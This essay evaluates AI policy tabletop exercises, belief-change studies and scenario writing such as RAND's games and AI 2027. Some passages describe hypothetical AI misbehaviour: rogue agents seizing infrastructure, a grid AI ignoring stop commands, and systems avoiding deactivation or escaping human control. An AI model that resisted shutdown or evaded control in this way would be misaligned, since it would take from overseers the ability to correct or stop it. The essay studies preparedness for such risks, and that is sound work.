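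Another finding is that governments need their own technical capacity to evaluate AI models. That may well be true, but the players had to rely on the developer's account of FlowGPT because the scenario gave them no trustworthy alternative. An exercise can make such dependence vivid, but establishing whether it exists in Germany or the Netherlands requires examining what their governments can test.

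### What an after-action report can establish

After-action reports are useful for identifying gaps that the players noticed. Officials with forty minutes to choose a response quickly discover, for example, that they don't know who can switch off a fleet of delivery robots. In the Robot Insurgency games, players wondered whether the government could order such a shutdown, how it would work with foreign manufacturers, and whether a switch would still function once an attacker controlled the software. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines. A ministry can follow up on these questions whatever it thinks of the scenario.

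The reports can also show which beliefs a decision depends on. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This result is useful for planning real meetings, where people who disagree about a definition may otherwise spend their time arguing about policy.

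None of this shows whether the players' beliefs changed. The method that Smith and colleagues describe includes no questions about what players believed before or after the game. The closest it comes is inviting players to look back on the first turn, but that review is about how well the response worked. If a former deputy secretary says that attribution is difficult, the notes would not show whether they learned this in the game or already believed it.

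Players also speak in character. RAND asks for only light role-play, but a player in the Treasury's role is still supposed to represent its interests. A player who heads a cyber agency in the game may demand a bigger cyber budget while privately thinking the agency has plenty of money. A report also can't show what happened after the exercise. A list of recommended capabilities records what players asked for, and some may have forgotten it soon afterwards.

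RAND could fill part of this gap with little extra work. Its 52 games had room for about 700 players, and the 26 games in its synthesis would make two groups of 13 sessions each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. RAND could randomly assign sessions to two different scenarios and have every player fill in a card with three probabilities and a ranking of priorities, once on arrival and again a week later. Organisers may worry that this would make senior guests feel like test subjects, and some would surely mind, but the card takes only a few minutes to fill in.

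A card would also have let RAND check the players' estimates against events. The Robot Insurgency attack takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened. The scenario was never a forecast, so this doesn't count against it. But if the fifty players had stated the chance of such an attack by then, before and after the game, RAND would now know whether playing made their estimates more or less accurate.

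### How the design steers the conclusions

Experts in the freight workshops moved towards investments that suited the scenario they had worked through. Organisers of AI exercises have the same influence over participants when they choose a scenario. The Robot Insurgency team, for example, wanted to study both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They acknowledged that it is unclear how loss of control would come about, but emphasised it because people often describe its potential scale as very large. In the second turn, they confirmed that a rogue AI was responsible. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far, and the scenario writers had decided how far it spread.

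The writers also supplied some of the options. When the game begins, the government is already considering military action and a shutdown of digital systems, and the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared. Players in all four games then asked for ways to shut systems down. They may have wanted this without the suggestion, but their doubts about whether a shutdown would work are more informative than their interest in one. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between games to sharpen the discussion, so earlier groups' reactions helped shape the version that later groups played.

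A comparison of the scenarios makes the influence easier to see.

| Scenario | What players wanted |
|---|---|
| Two Moonshots: China announces a $200 billion AGI project, and an American company claims to have AGI already | Credible technical verification, ways of working with AI companies, faster analysis and action |
| Robot Insurgency: rogue AI agents seize machines and infrastructure | Targeted shutdowns, rapid analysis of AI models, backups for critical infrastructure |
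| Viral Uplift: a biological threat | Monitoring of proliferation, biological surveillance and early warning, intelligence and counterintelligence |
| FlowGPT: criminals exploit a state-backed AI model | Agreed crisis thresholds, reviews of cyberdefence, independent evaluation of AI models |

The Viral Uplift entries come from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Players reasonably ask for measures that fit the threat they face, such as biological surveillance for a biological threat or off switches for hostile robots. The frequency of a request is therefore not a good measure of its importance, because organisers could double the requests for off switches by running the robot scenario twice as often.

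Three of these four exercises produced a request for the ability to analyse or test AI models quickly, without relying entirely on the companies that make them. A request that recurs in very different scenarios deserves more weight, but RAND staff ran all four exercises and used the same format, in which a crisis surprises an unprepared government. Almost anyone in that situation would want better information. A scenario in which a government ignores excellent information might produce different advice.

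The speed of events in a game can also persuade players. In the first official version of Intelligence Rising, the designers made AI advance faster than they thought most likely. They did this partly so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had expected, and partly to keep world politics recognisable during the game. By 2024 the designers had found, to their dismay, that the exaggerated pace was surprisingly close to the real one. Players who came away expecting faster progress were therefore probably better informed than before. But this was partly luck, because the game would have been just as persuasive if AI had stalled in 2021.

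Facilitators can hope that players will reach a particular conclusion. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, because it would be great to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. Many experts share that view, but it can still produce a demand effect when the person who holds it also narrates the story and judges which actions succeed.

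Even the question a group is given can influence what it reports. A group that has to discuss how to collaborate is unlikely to report that collaboration is the wrong remedy. After an AI tabletop exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one participant praised the event in a blog post, *Thoughts*, but thought the question of how to enable collaboration between government and business was too broad. The participant would rather have asked what information each side lacked and what it would gain from sharing.

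Players who already know about AI improve the policy discussion, but they are a poor test of whether an exercise raises awareness. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or whose responsibilities AGI might affect, then added people who had shown an interest in AI and others recommended by invitees or its own experts. According to the Intelligence Rising slides, players are there because of their background in developing or regulating AI. Officials who think AGI is a marketing term would be the best test, but they are the least likely to accept an invitation.

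### Sponsors and the missing good news

RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency games with its own income and gifts from supporters, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of these donors also fund work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and the reports contain no sign that they do. But if philanthropists who worry about catastrophe pay for most of the exercises, officials will mostly encounter catastrophic scenarios, even if every organiser is independent.

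The scenarios are heavily weighted towards threats. Every game in RAND's synthesis presents a future in which advances in AGI outpace governance. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the British Government Office for Science wrote for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, explains that it deliberately leaves out any future that is largely benign or favourable. That focus is reasonable for a safety summit, but a minister who saw only those scenarios might ban an AI system that reads hospital scans because she can picture its failures but not the cancers it would find.

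Intelligence Rising leaves more room for good outcomes, since teams can win by developing transformative AI safely. Google DeepMind went further in this direction when it worked with the charity that runs Intelligence Rising to design Science 2030, a game about how AI may affect science and society. Brammer and colleagues explain that DeepMind chose the topic because it thinks science could be the most consequential use of AI. The designers present the game as a way to find both emerging risks and breakthroughs, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

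This change of subject is welcome, but it has the same problem in reverse, because DeepMind sells AI and would benefit if officials came to associate it with scientific breakthroughs. An organiser who wants balance could take a scenario from each kind of sponsor and ask each to comment on the other's. A simpler check is to count the minutes players spend on harms and on benefits and publish the figures in the after-action report.

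AI companies also hold exercises for their own staff. CSER says that leading AI laboratories have used Intelligence Rising, and Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies rehearse the aftermath of a disaster. These exercises may matter more than the government ones, because company executives can delay a release or cut off a system within hours, while a minister may first need a new law. Rehearsing the aftermath could lead executives to invest in preventing the disaster, but it could also leave them with a prepared press statement and more confidence that they would cope. Outsiders can learn little from these exercises unless companies publish what they found.

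### Rehearsal rather than prediction

The organisers have a good answer to much of this criticism. Girven writes that the goal of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues add that governments probably won't be able to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, because its effects could be enormous and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises. If they are right, officials should practise handling them, and a dramatic scenario with few hopeful features is the right tool for that.

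RAND has used nine scenarios with many different groups, and its analysts can look for patterns across them, which helps protect the analysts from giving too much weight to any one scenario. Players get less of this protection because each session covers only one. An official who attends only the Robot Insurgency game, for example, has rehearsed a single possible future.

The fire drill comparison is also limited because people in a fire drill already know roughly how often buildings burn down, from the news, insurance premiums and the rarity of real alarms. Few officials have comparable information about rogue AI, so the exercise itself may shape how likely they think it is. Organisers can reduce this problem by spending five minutes of the two hours telling players where specialists disagree about how likely the scenario is.

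Researchers can also test whether the games make players better prepared. Girven describes the games as a way to rehearse crisis response, but none of the published findings compares people who have rehearsed with people who haven't. RAND could invite some officials back for a second, unrelated scenario and run the same scenario with officials of similar rank who have never played. Judges who didn't know which group was which could read the transcripts and record how long each group took to agree on who was in charge, whether it noticed that two of its plans conflicted, and how often it asked for information it needed. If the experienced groups did no better, RAND would have reason to change the format, even if every player had enjoyed the first game and left worried about AI.

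## Measured changes in beliefs about AI risk

RAND's notetakers recorded what players said in AI exercises, but not what they believed before and after. Other researchers have asked before-and-after questions about AI, but their respondents were the audience of a public talk, AI experts who read an essay, and graduate students who studied past AI failures. The most complete survey of real decision-makers before and after an exercise is about climate change.

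### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

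In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report how the audience's views changed. Attendees estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before and after answers for 89 of them. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among these 89 people, 29 moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band.

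| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The row for experts depends on two people, who each dropped by about 20 points. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about a one-in-twelve chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). The trend across the other groups is better supported, but attendees reported how much they had heard "before today" only after the event, and people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they can't have known much beforehand.

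Randomised evidence on other subjects is consistent with this. In the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people felt closer to the topic after writing a personal scenario than after reading an expert's story. The difference was 0.55 standard deviations among those who knew little about the topic and 0.16 among the rest. In both of their experiments, the gains came mainly from a drop in the number of participants who thought the issue had very little to do with them. An organiser who wants to change minds would therefore probably achieve more with a transport minister who has never been briefed on AI than with a cyber minister who has been briefed many times.

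The Harvard audience also rated the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. About 65 of the 89 people already strongly agreed at the start, so their ratings could not rise. Of the 24 or so whose ratings could, a net 11 moved to strong agreement. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain why newcomers changed their probability estimates more than experts did, because all the groups started with similar estimates.

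People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not a representative sample. In a July 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that attendees may have felt pressure to report more concern after a talk arguing for it. The polling was anonymous, which reduces that pressure, but one of the people analysing the answers had just given the talk.

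Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among people who had heard only a little. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. That may be so, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour can raise confidence whether or not the speaker is right. Before the event, how much people had heard was not significantly related to their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, people who had heard less beforehand tended to give higher estimates. Either the newcomers raised their estimates too far or the experts were too slow to change theirs, and the survey can't show which.

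The event was quite different from a scenario exercise with decision-makers. Most of the audience listened, nobody took a role, and the largest groups were people with jobs outside academia and retired people. The question was also about a future in which hardly anyone intervenes, whereas officials attend exercises to work out how to intervene. After an exercise, a minister could raise her answer yet become more optimistic about the actual future, because she now expects governments to act.

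### Experiments with short texts

With short texts, researchers can vary one thing at a time, whereas a talk combines arguments, a speaker's manner and the reactions of a crowd. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more when a danger is predicted to come sooner. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read a passage in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The passage gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

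UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that giving readers nearer dates generally did not raise their concern about job loss or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the researchers pooled the three passages, reading one did raise concern, but it did not change policy views. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The study is therefore unlikely to have missed an important effect of the dates.

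*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. That is plausible, but there may be little difference to explain, since one effect can be statistically significant while another of almost the same size is not. If credibility does matter, organisers who set a scenario just a year ahead to make it urgent may fail to convince the people they most want to persuade.

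This experiment differs greatly from a scenario exercise. Participants read a paragraph, made no decisions and answered questions about jobs rather than catastrophe. They also answered in early 2024, and people who read a warning about AI and jobs today have seen much more of what AI can do. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a shorter timeline in the opening briefing will be enough to change what officials support.

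Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who build or study AI, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each to read an excerpt that took less than five minutes. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which vividly describes a near future in which AI advances very fast. Others came from computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why AI systems may not do what people want and from Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies. The comparison group read a magazine article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction.

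Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario shifted answers about as much as the magazine article did. Field thinks that experts have a settled view of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and resist evidence against their view. When he asked what was wrong with the readings, one participant answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

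The experiment was too small to establish that a scenario has no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 in each group, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if it was about 0.84 standard deviations or more. Even if people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), the threshold would be about 0.6. A medium-sized effect, which would satisfy most organisers, could easily have gone undetected. The result is still evidence against the idea that a few vivid pages will greatly change specialists' views.

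In a small test on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have discussed AI risk for years, the experimenter recruited 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them first imagined being the president of the United States. In the scenario, China has built an AI system that is rapidly improving itself and will soon control its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate attack. Of this group, 38% authorised the attack. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation within the next hundred years.

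| Cooperation between the United States and China | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

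Imagining the crisis made cooperation seem more likely, which is encouraging because the experimenter had wondered whether talk of such crises might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that differences this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the crisis had no effect. But all four questions described cooperation, so the results can't rule out that imagining the crisis made every dramatic event seem more likely, including a war between the two countries. Testing this would have required at least one question, such as the likelihood of war, for which the hopeful explanation predicted a lower estimate.

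Of the AI studies, this one is closest in form to a tabletop exercise, because participants took a role and made a decision under pressure. However, it lasted minutes rather than hours, with no discussion and no consequences, and the participants were already familiar with the idea of an AI crisis. The experimenter describes it as a small pilot.

### Working through past failures

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) examined which risks people consider, whereas the other studies measured how worried people were or how likely they thought something was. RiskLens is a system that matches an AI product with past failures of similar AI systems, drawn from a collection of 2,034 incidents. It then uses a language model to write scenarios of how something comparable might happen to the product.

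Twenty-one students and researchers with AI experience each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the incidents and scenarios, and revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. One participant who had begun with technical risks added ethical, governance and bias-related concerns. Another turned a list of risks into a sequence of steps, from imagining scenarios to planning how to prevent them. Participants agreed more strongly with the claim that they now considered a broader range of risks than with the claim that they had become better at deciding which mattered most.

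Tang and colleagues asked for drawings before and after, which tests breadth better than a question about concern does. But they illustrate the change with examples and self-ratings, and do not report how many kinds of risk each person listed. They had no control group and note that they cannot attribute the changes to the system alone. Many participants would probably have listed more risks after an hour of thinking hard about a product without help. Participants had just seen incidents sorted into categories, so some may have copied the categories without changing what they would look for in the next product.

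The use of real incidents is worth copying in exercises for officials. One participant said their first judgement was a gut feeling, and that the descriptions and sources let them justify the rating. A health minister who reads how a real triage system went wrong learns that this can happen, which she couldn't learn from an invented failure. But a database of failures doesn't show how many triage systems have worked properly, which she would need to know to say how likely hers is to fail.

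### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about the risk from AI would change their minds if they had more time to discuss it. It brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

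Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's estimate fell, and it is not clear that argument caused this. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

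Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The participants' disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems with dangerous autonomy, including an ability to avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

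The groups differed more deeply about what is normal. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants reasoned from the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species such as large mammals. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years, with sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% that AI would have severe negative effects, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. An exercise that covers only the next decade might therefore show sharp disagreement between officials who largely agree about where AI could eventually lead.

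The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and none of them worked through a shared scenario or took part as an officeholder. Most officials have less settled views on AI, so their beliefs may be easier to change. But 80 hours of careful debate hardly changed committed sceptics' estimates, so organisers have little reason to expect that a two-hour game would change them more.

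These estimates are now out of date, and events since then appear to have changed experts' views more than debate changed the forecasters'. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, to 2047. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find a similar shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, whose central estimates were in the 2030s by early 2026. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021.

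These shifts concern timelines rather than the estimated chance of catastrophe, so they can't be compared directly with the results of the eight-week debate. They do show how much opinions can change while an organiser waits six months to send a second survey. Sarma and colleagues also report that different wordings of a question about the same kind of AI can shift the expected date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the experts' estimates moved in that year.

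Disagreement about AI timelines and risk has persisted despite new evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Philip Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg and others, found similar median forecasts among economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. As in 2023, people who agree about the near future may still disagree about what happens later, so an exercise can bring a group's short-term forecasts closer together without resolving its main disagreement.

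### Leaders in a climate simulator

En-ROADS is a free online model in which users change climate policies, such as a carbon price or support for electric transport, and immediately see the effects on temperature, energy prices and air pollution. MIT Sloan School of Management and the think tank Climate Interactive developed it. Facilitators have used it with officials and executives in workshops and in a role-play of a UN climate conference, where delegations represent governments, conventional energy, clean technology, finance, and forests and agriculture.

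*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) studied 949 participants in 37 of these sessions. The participants included state representatives, foreign service officers, and executives in technology, energy and finance. About 32% answered surveys before and after, according to UMass Lowell (2026), and the researchers also interviewed 42 people.

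Unlike the AI studies, this one tested knowledge against a standard. Participants judged how much various policies would limit warming. After the exercise, they were better at identifying effective policies, such as carbon pricing, methane cuts and more efficient buildings, and they recognised more often that some popular ideas, such as planting trees, do little to reduce emissions in the near term. If they had only become more enthusiastic about climate policy, they would have rated everything more highly, so the mixture of higher and lower ratings is good evidence of learning.

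Participants also attached more personal importance to climate change and felt more able to contribute to solutions. Rooney-Varga and colleagues call these gains statistically significant in their conference abstract but don't give their size. The gains could be very small. With about 290 matched pairs of answers, an average rise of 0.12 standard deviations of the individual changes would be statistically significant. If those changes had a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the average rise would be 0.12 points.

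The people who didn't answer are a larger problem. If 60% of the 290 respondents left more motivated, the share among all 949 participants could be anywhere between 18% and 88%. The study also had no comparison group, and several of the researchers belong to the organisations that built the simulator. This matters less for the knowledge questions than for the motivation questions, because a participant who wants to please still has to know the right answers.

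Most interviewees said they had taken or planned some action, such as cutting their own emissions, setting an internal carbon price or shifting investment. They were about 4% of the participants, and those who reported plans may not carry them out. As a more convincing measure, the team's *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?* proposes comparing what leaders say and do in public before and after a session, using a group of more than 1,500. The results Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe come from the surveys and interviews.

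Better knowledge may not move people to act. An earlier analysis of World Climate, a related role-play, found that people whose feelings about climate change grew stronger were more likely to want to learn and do more. Gains in knowledge were not linked to this motivation. These were associations, so something else may explain them, but they give organisers a reason to report knowledge and motivation separately.

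### What carries over to AI

The practical lessons carry over best to AI exercises. Busy leaders will take part in a simulation and some will answer two surveys about it, though organisers of AI exercises should aim for a response rate much higher than a third. Virtual sessions produced similar results to in-person ones, which is encouraging for organisers who can't bring ministers together in person. Conversation also seems to matter, since a quarter of the interviewees said contact with other participants influenced what they learned and planned to do.

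The sense of hope may be harder to reproduce in an AI exercise. En-ROADS players can keep changing climate policies until they find a combination that works, and many left feeling more capable. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Both groups might say afterwards that their subject had become more important to them, but only the climate group had practised solving it. An AI exercise could let players return to the year before the attack, spend a fixed budget on prevention, and replay the crisis to see whether their choices helped.

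The developers of the climate simulator En-ROADS have tested it against historical data and other models, but no comparable model shows how a given safety law would change the chance of losing control of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe AI forecasting as immature because researchers lack a stock of past forecasts to check against events and outsiders have not validated the influential models. In an AI game, the facilitator decides which policies succeed, so players whose answers move towards the facilitator's have learned what the facilitator believes. Evaluators can't mark this as knowledge in the way that the climate researchers could. They can mark only answers about present facts, such as how many engineers can still run the grid by hand.

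Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, because a decision-maker can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether she can do anything about the risk. Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, might put the chance of a serious AI-caused blackout in the next decade at 10% without manual backup controls and 4% with them. If the blackout would cost £2 billion, the controls would save an expected £120 million and be worth their £100 million price. If an exercise raised both estimates by ten points, she would be much more worried but have no better reason to buy the controls. Learning from an exercise that the controls would hardly ever work would save the ministry money, even though the blackout would seem no less likely.

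Leaders probably also have more settled views on climate than on advanced AI, so an AI exercise might change more minds than a climate exercise would. That would be welcome if the scenario were sound, but a bad scenario would also have more influence.

### AI 2027 and its readers

A written scenario can reach people who would not spend an afternoon in a role-play. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, a race with China continues and humanity loses control of AI. In the other, the leading American company slows down and humans stay in control.

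The scenario's best-documented senior reader is JD Vance, the US vice president. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), which covers AI's effects on society alongside religion, immigration and trade. Vance said he had read the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author and a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, and worried about the subject. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

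Commentators drew opposite conclusions from this answer. One thought that *AI 2027* had failed completely, because Vance still thought a pause might harm America in a race with China. Another thought it remarkable that a single piece of writing had led a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable at all. Both assumed that the scenario had influenced him, but nobody had recorded his views beforehand. He may have worried about AI for years and chosen to read the scenario for that reason. The scenario could even have made him both more open to a pause and more wary of one, since it dramatises both the loss of control and the race with China.

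Readers who mention a document in public are also not a representative sample of everyone who read it. An official who stopped reading early has no reason to tell an interviewer, and one who was alarmed by it may prefer to keep quiet. Vance's remark therefore shows that the scenario reached someone with power, which is rare for a report, but not that it changed his beliefs or actions.

A fair test would send the scenario to a random half of a list of officials and survey everyone a month later. The test would have to be very large, because most people don't read what they receive. If one in five officials read the scenario, and reading it raised their estimate of some risk by ten percentage points, the average difference between the two halves would be only two points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,450 officials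 in each half, or 4,900 in total, which is more than nine times the membership of the US Congress. A scenario exercise is easier to test in this respect, because almost everyone who attends goes through the scenario.

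## How groups accept or resist an unwelcome scenario

Surveys record what each participant believes after an exercise, but ministries and companies make most decisions in groups. Before a group can act on a scenario, its members have to agree on what it means, and they may settle on an interpretation that lets them carry on as before.

### From an interruption to a shared story

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick studied how people in an organisation agree on what is going on when events are surprising or ambiguous, a process he called sensemaking. His *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) describes people who act largely out of habit until something unexpected interrupts them. In his account, as Langley and Rieple (2023) summarise it in *How managers' perceptions about dynamic complexity change*, the interruption causes physical arousal, which warns people that something needs their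 attention. They then pick out a few details, or cues, that seem to explain the surprise and build a story around them. Once the story lets them get on with their work, they tend to stop looking for a better one.

Weick argued that such a story needs to be plausible more than accurate. He retold an anecdote about soldiers lost in a snowstorm in the Alps. They had given up hope until one of them found a map in his pocket. They calmed down, found their bearings and walked back to camp, where their lieutenant saw that the map was of the Pyrenees. The wrong map got the soldiers moving, and they could use the landscape to correct their course as they went. Officials planning for an AI-caused blackout may get no such feedback for ten years, so they could follow a wrong story for all that time.

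Suppose that Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, and four colleagues have just played the grid exercise. All five had assumed that an engineer could switch off the AI system, so the interruption comes when it ignores a second command to stop. Pritchard notices that the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired. The team's lawyer notices that the contract has no penalty for ignoring a command, and the head of procurement notices that the supplier took forty minutes to answer the phone. On the train home, the lawyer says that the real problem was a bad contract, and the whole group agrees by Monday.

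The story is plausible because it accounts for two of the three cues, blames someone outside the ministry and suggests a remedy the team knows how to carry out. But it leaves out the retired engineers, so the ministry could negotiate an excellent contract and still be unable to keep the lights on. Organisers could detect such omissions by asking each player to write two sentences about what went wrong before the group discusses it, and again a week later. If five different accounts have become one, the organisers can compare the two sets to see which cues the group dropped.

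### Surprise in role play

Langley and Rieple studied how a surprise during a game can weaken a fixed belief. One of them was advising a large consulting firm, which ran gaming workshops for three companies over a year. Teams of senior managers played as their own company and its competitors, and a computer model calculated how their decisions affected sales and profits over several simulated years.

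Managers at a drug company were sure that a consumer goods firm entering their market would not advertise heavily to the public, because doing so would lose money. Colleagues playing that firm spent at least ten times as much as expected and still made a profit. After that, the managers asked when this would happen rather than whether it could. At a British pensions company, some board members expected three years of rapid profit growth to continue. The four teams in their game cut prices and advertised so aggressively that they destroyed much of their companies' value. One executive asked whether this was a bit far-fetched, and the study describes senior managers afterwards as only "somewhat less complacent". Managers at a French food company concluded that they should concentrate on fewer products.

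Langley and Rieple think surprise worked because everyone felt it at once. The managers already felt competitive, pressed for time and afraid of losing face, but these feelings affected each manager differently and tended to divide the group. The managers also found the competitors' conduct credible because colleagues whose judgement they trusted had chosen it.

Organisers of AI exercises could test this idea. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, the players usually sit on the same committee and face an attack written into the scenario. If a colleague played the AI supplier and hid a fault to avoid a penalty, Pritchard might find the deception harder to dismiss than one described in a briefing. However, the colleague would be acting the way an energy official thinks a supplier behaves. The same limitation applied when American and European players played China in Intelligence Rising.

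The three workshops are weak evidence that surprise changed participants' minds. The researchers selected these companies because the discussions suggested that something interesting had happened, and they had no comparison group that played without a surprise. The companies were also paying clients. Langley and Rieple say this did not bias the result, because they noticed the role of surprise only when they analysed the transcripts. That makes it less likely that the facilitators were looking for surprise, but they and their clients still wanted the workshops to change minds. At the French company, managers reported exactly the lessons the designers had intended.

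The study also can't show that the new beliefs were more accurate. It calls the managers' earlier beliefs flawed, but the advertising campaign made a profit in a model the consultants had built. Better-controlled evidence comes from flight simulators, where pilots who had trained on unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise than pilots who had not. Those pilots were handling an emergency, though, rather than giving up a belief about their organisation.

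### A team that knew and did not change

Alarm can also make people cling to what they know. Perini (2024) defines strategic inertia as a top management team's failure to deliberately change course when changes in its surroundings have made its position unfit for the future. In calm conditions, though, inertia can prevent serious mistakes.

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe their largely unsuccessful attempt to help a team in this position. They interviewed nine senior managers at a large company they call Beta Co, then ran a scenario exercise with them. The managers already knew they were in trouble. One said that if they went on as they were, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". The same manager said the decision belonged to the board.

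Hodgkinson and Wright explained this with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, in which a person's response to a hard decision depends on how they answer four questions.

| Question | Response if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we don't change? | Carry on, with little stress |
| Are the risks serious if we do change? | Change, with little stress |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | Avoid the decision |
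| Is there enough time to look for one? | Search in a panic |

Only people who answer "yes" or "maybe" to all four questions search carefully and weigh what they find. Beta Co's managers saw serious risks in both staying and changing, and had little hope of a better solution. Janis and Mann predict that people in this position will reduce their stress in one or more of three ways.

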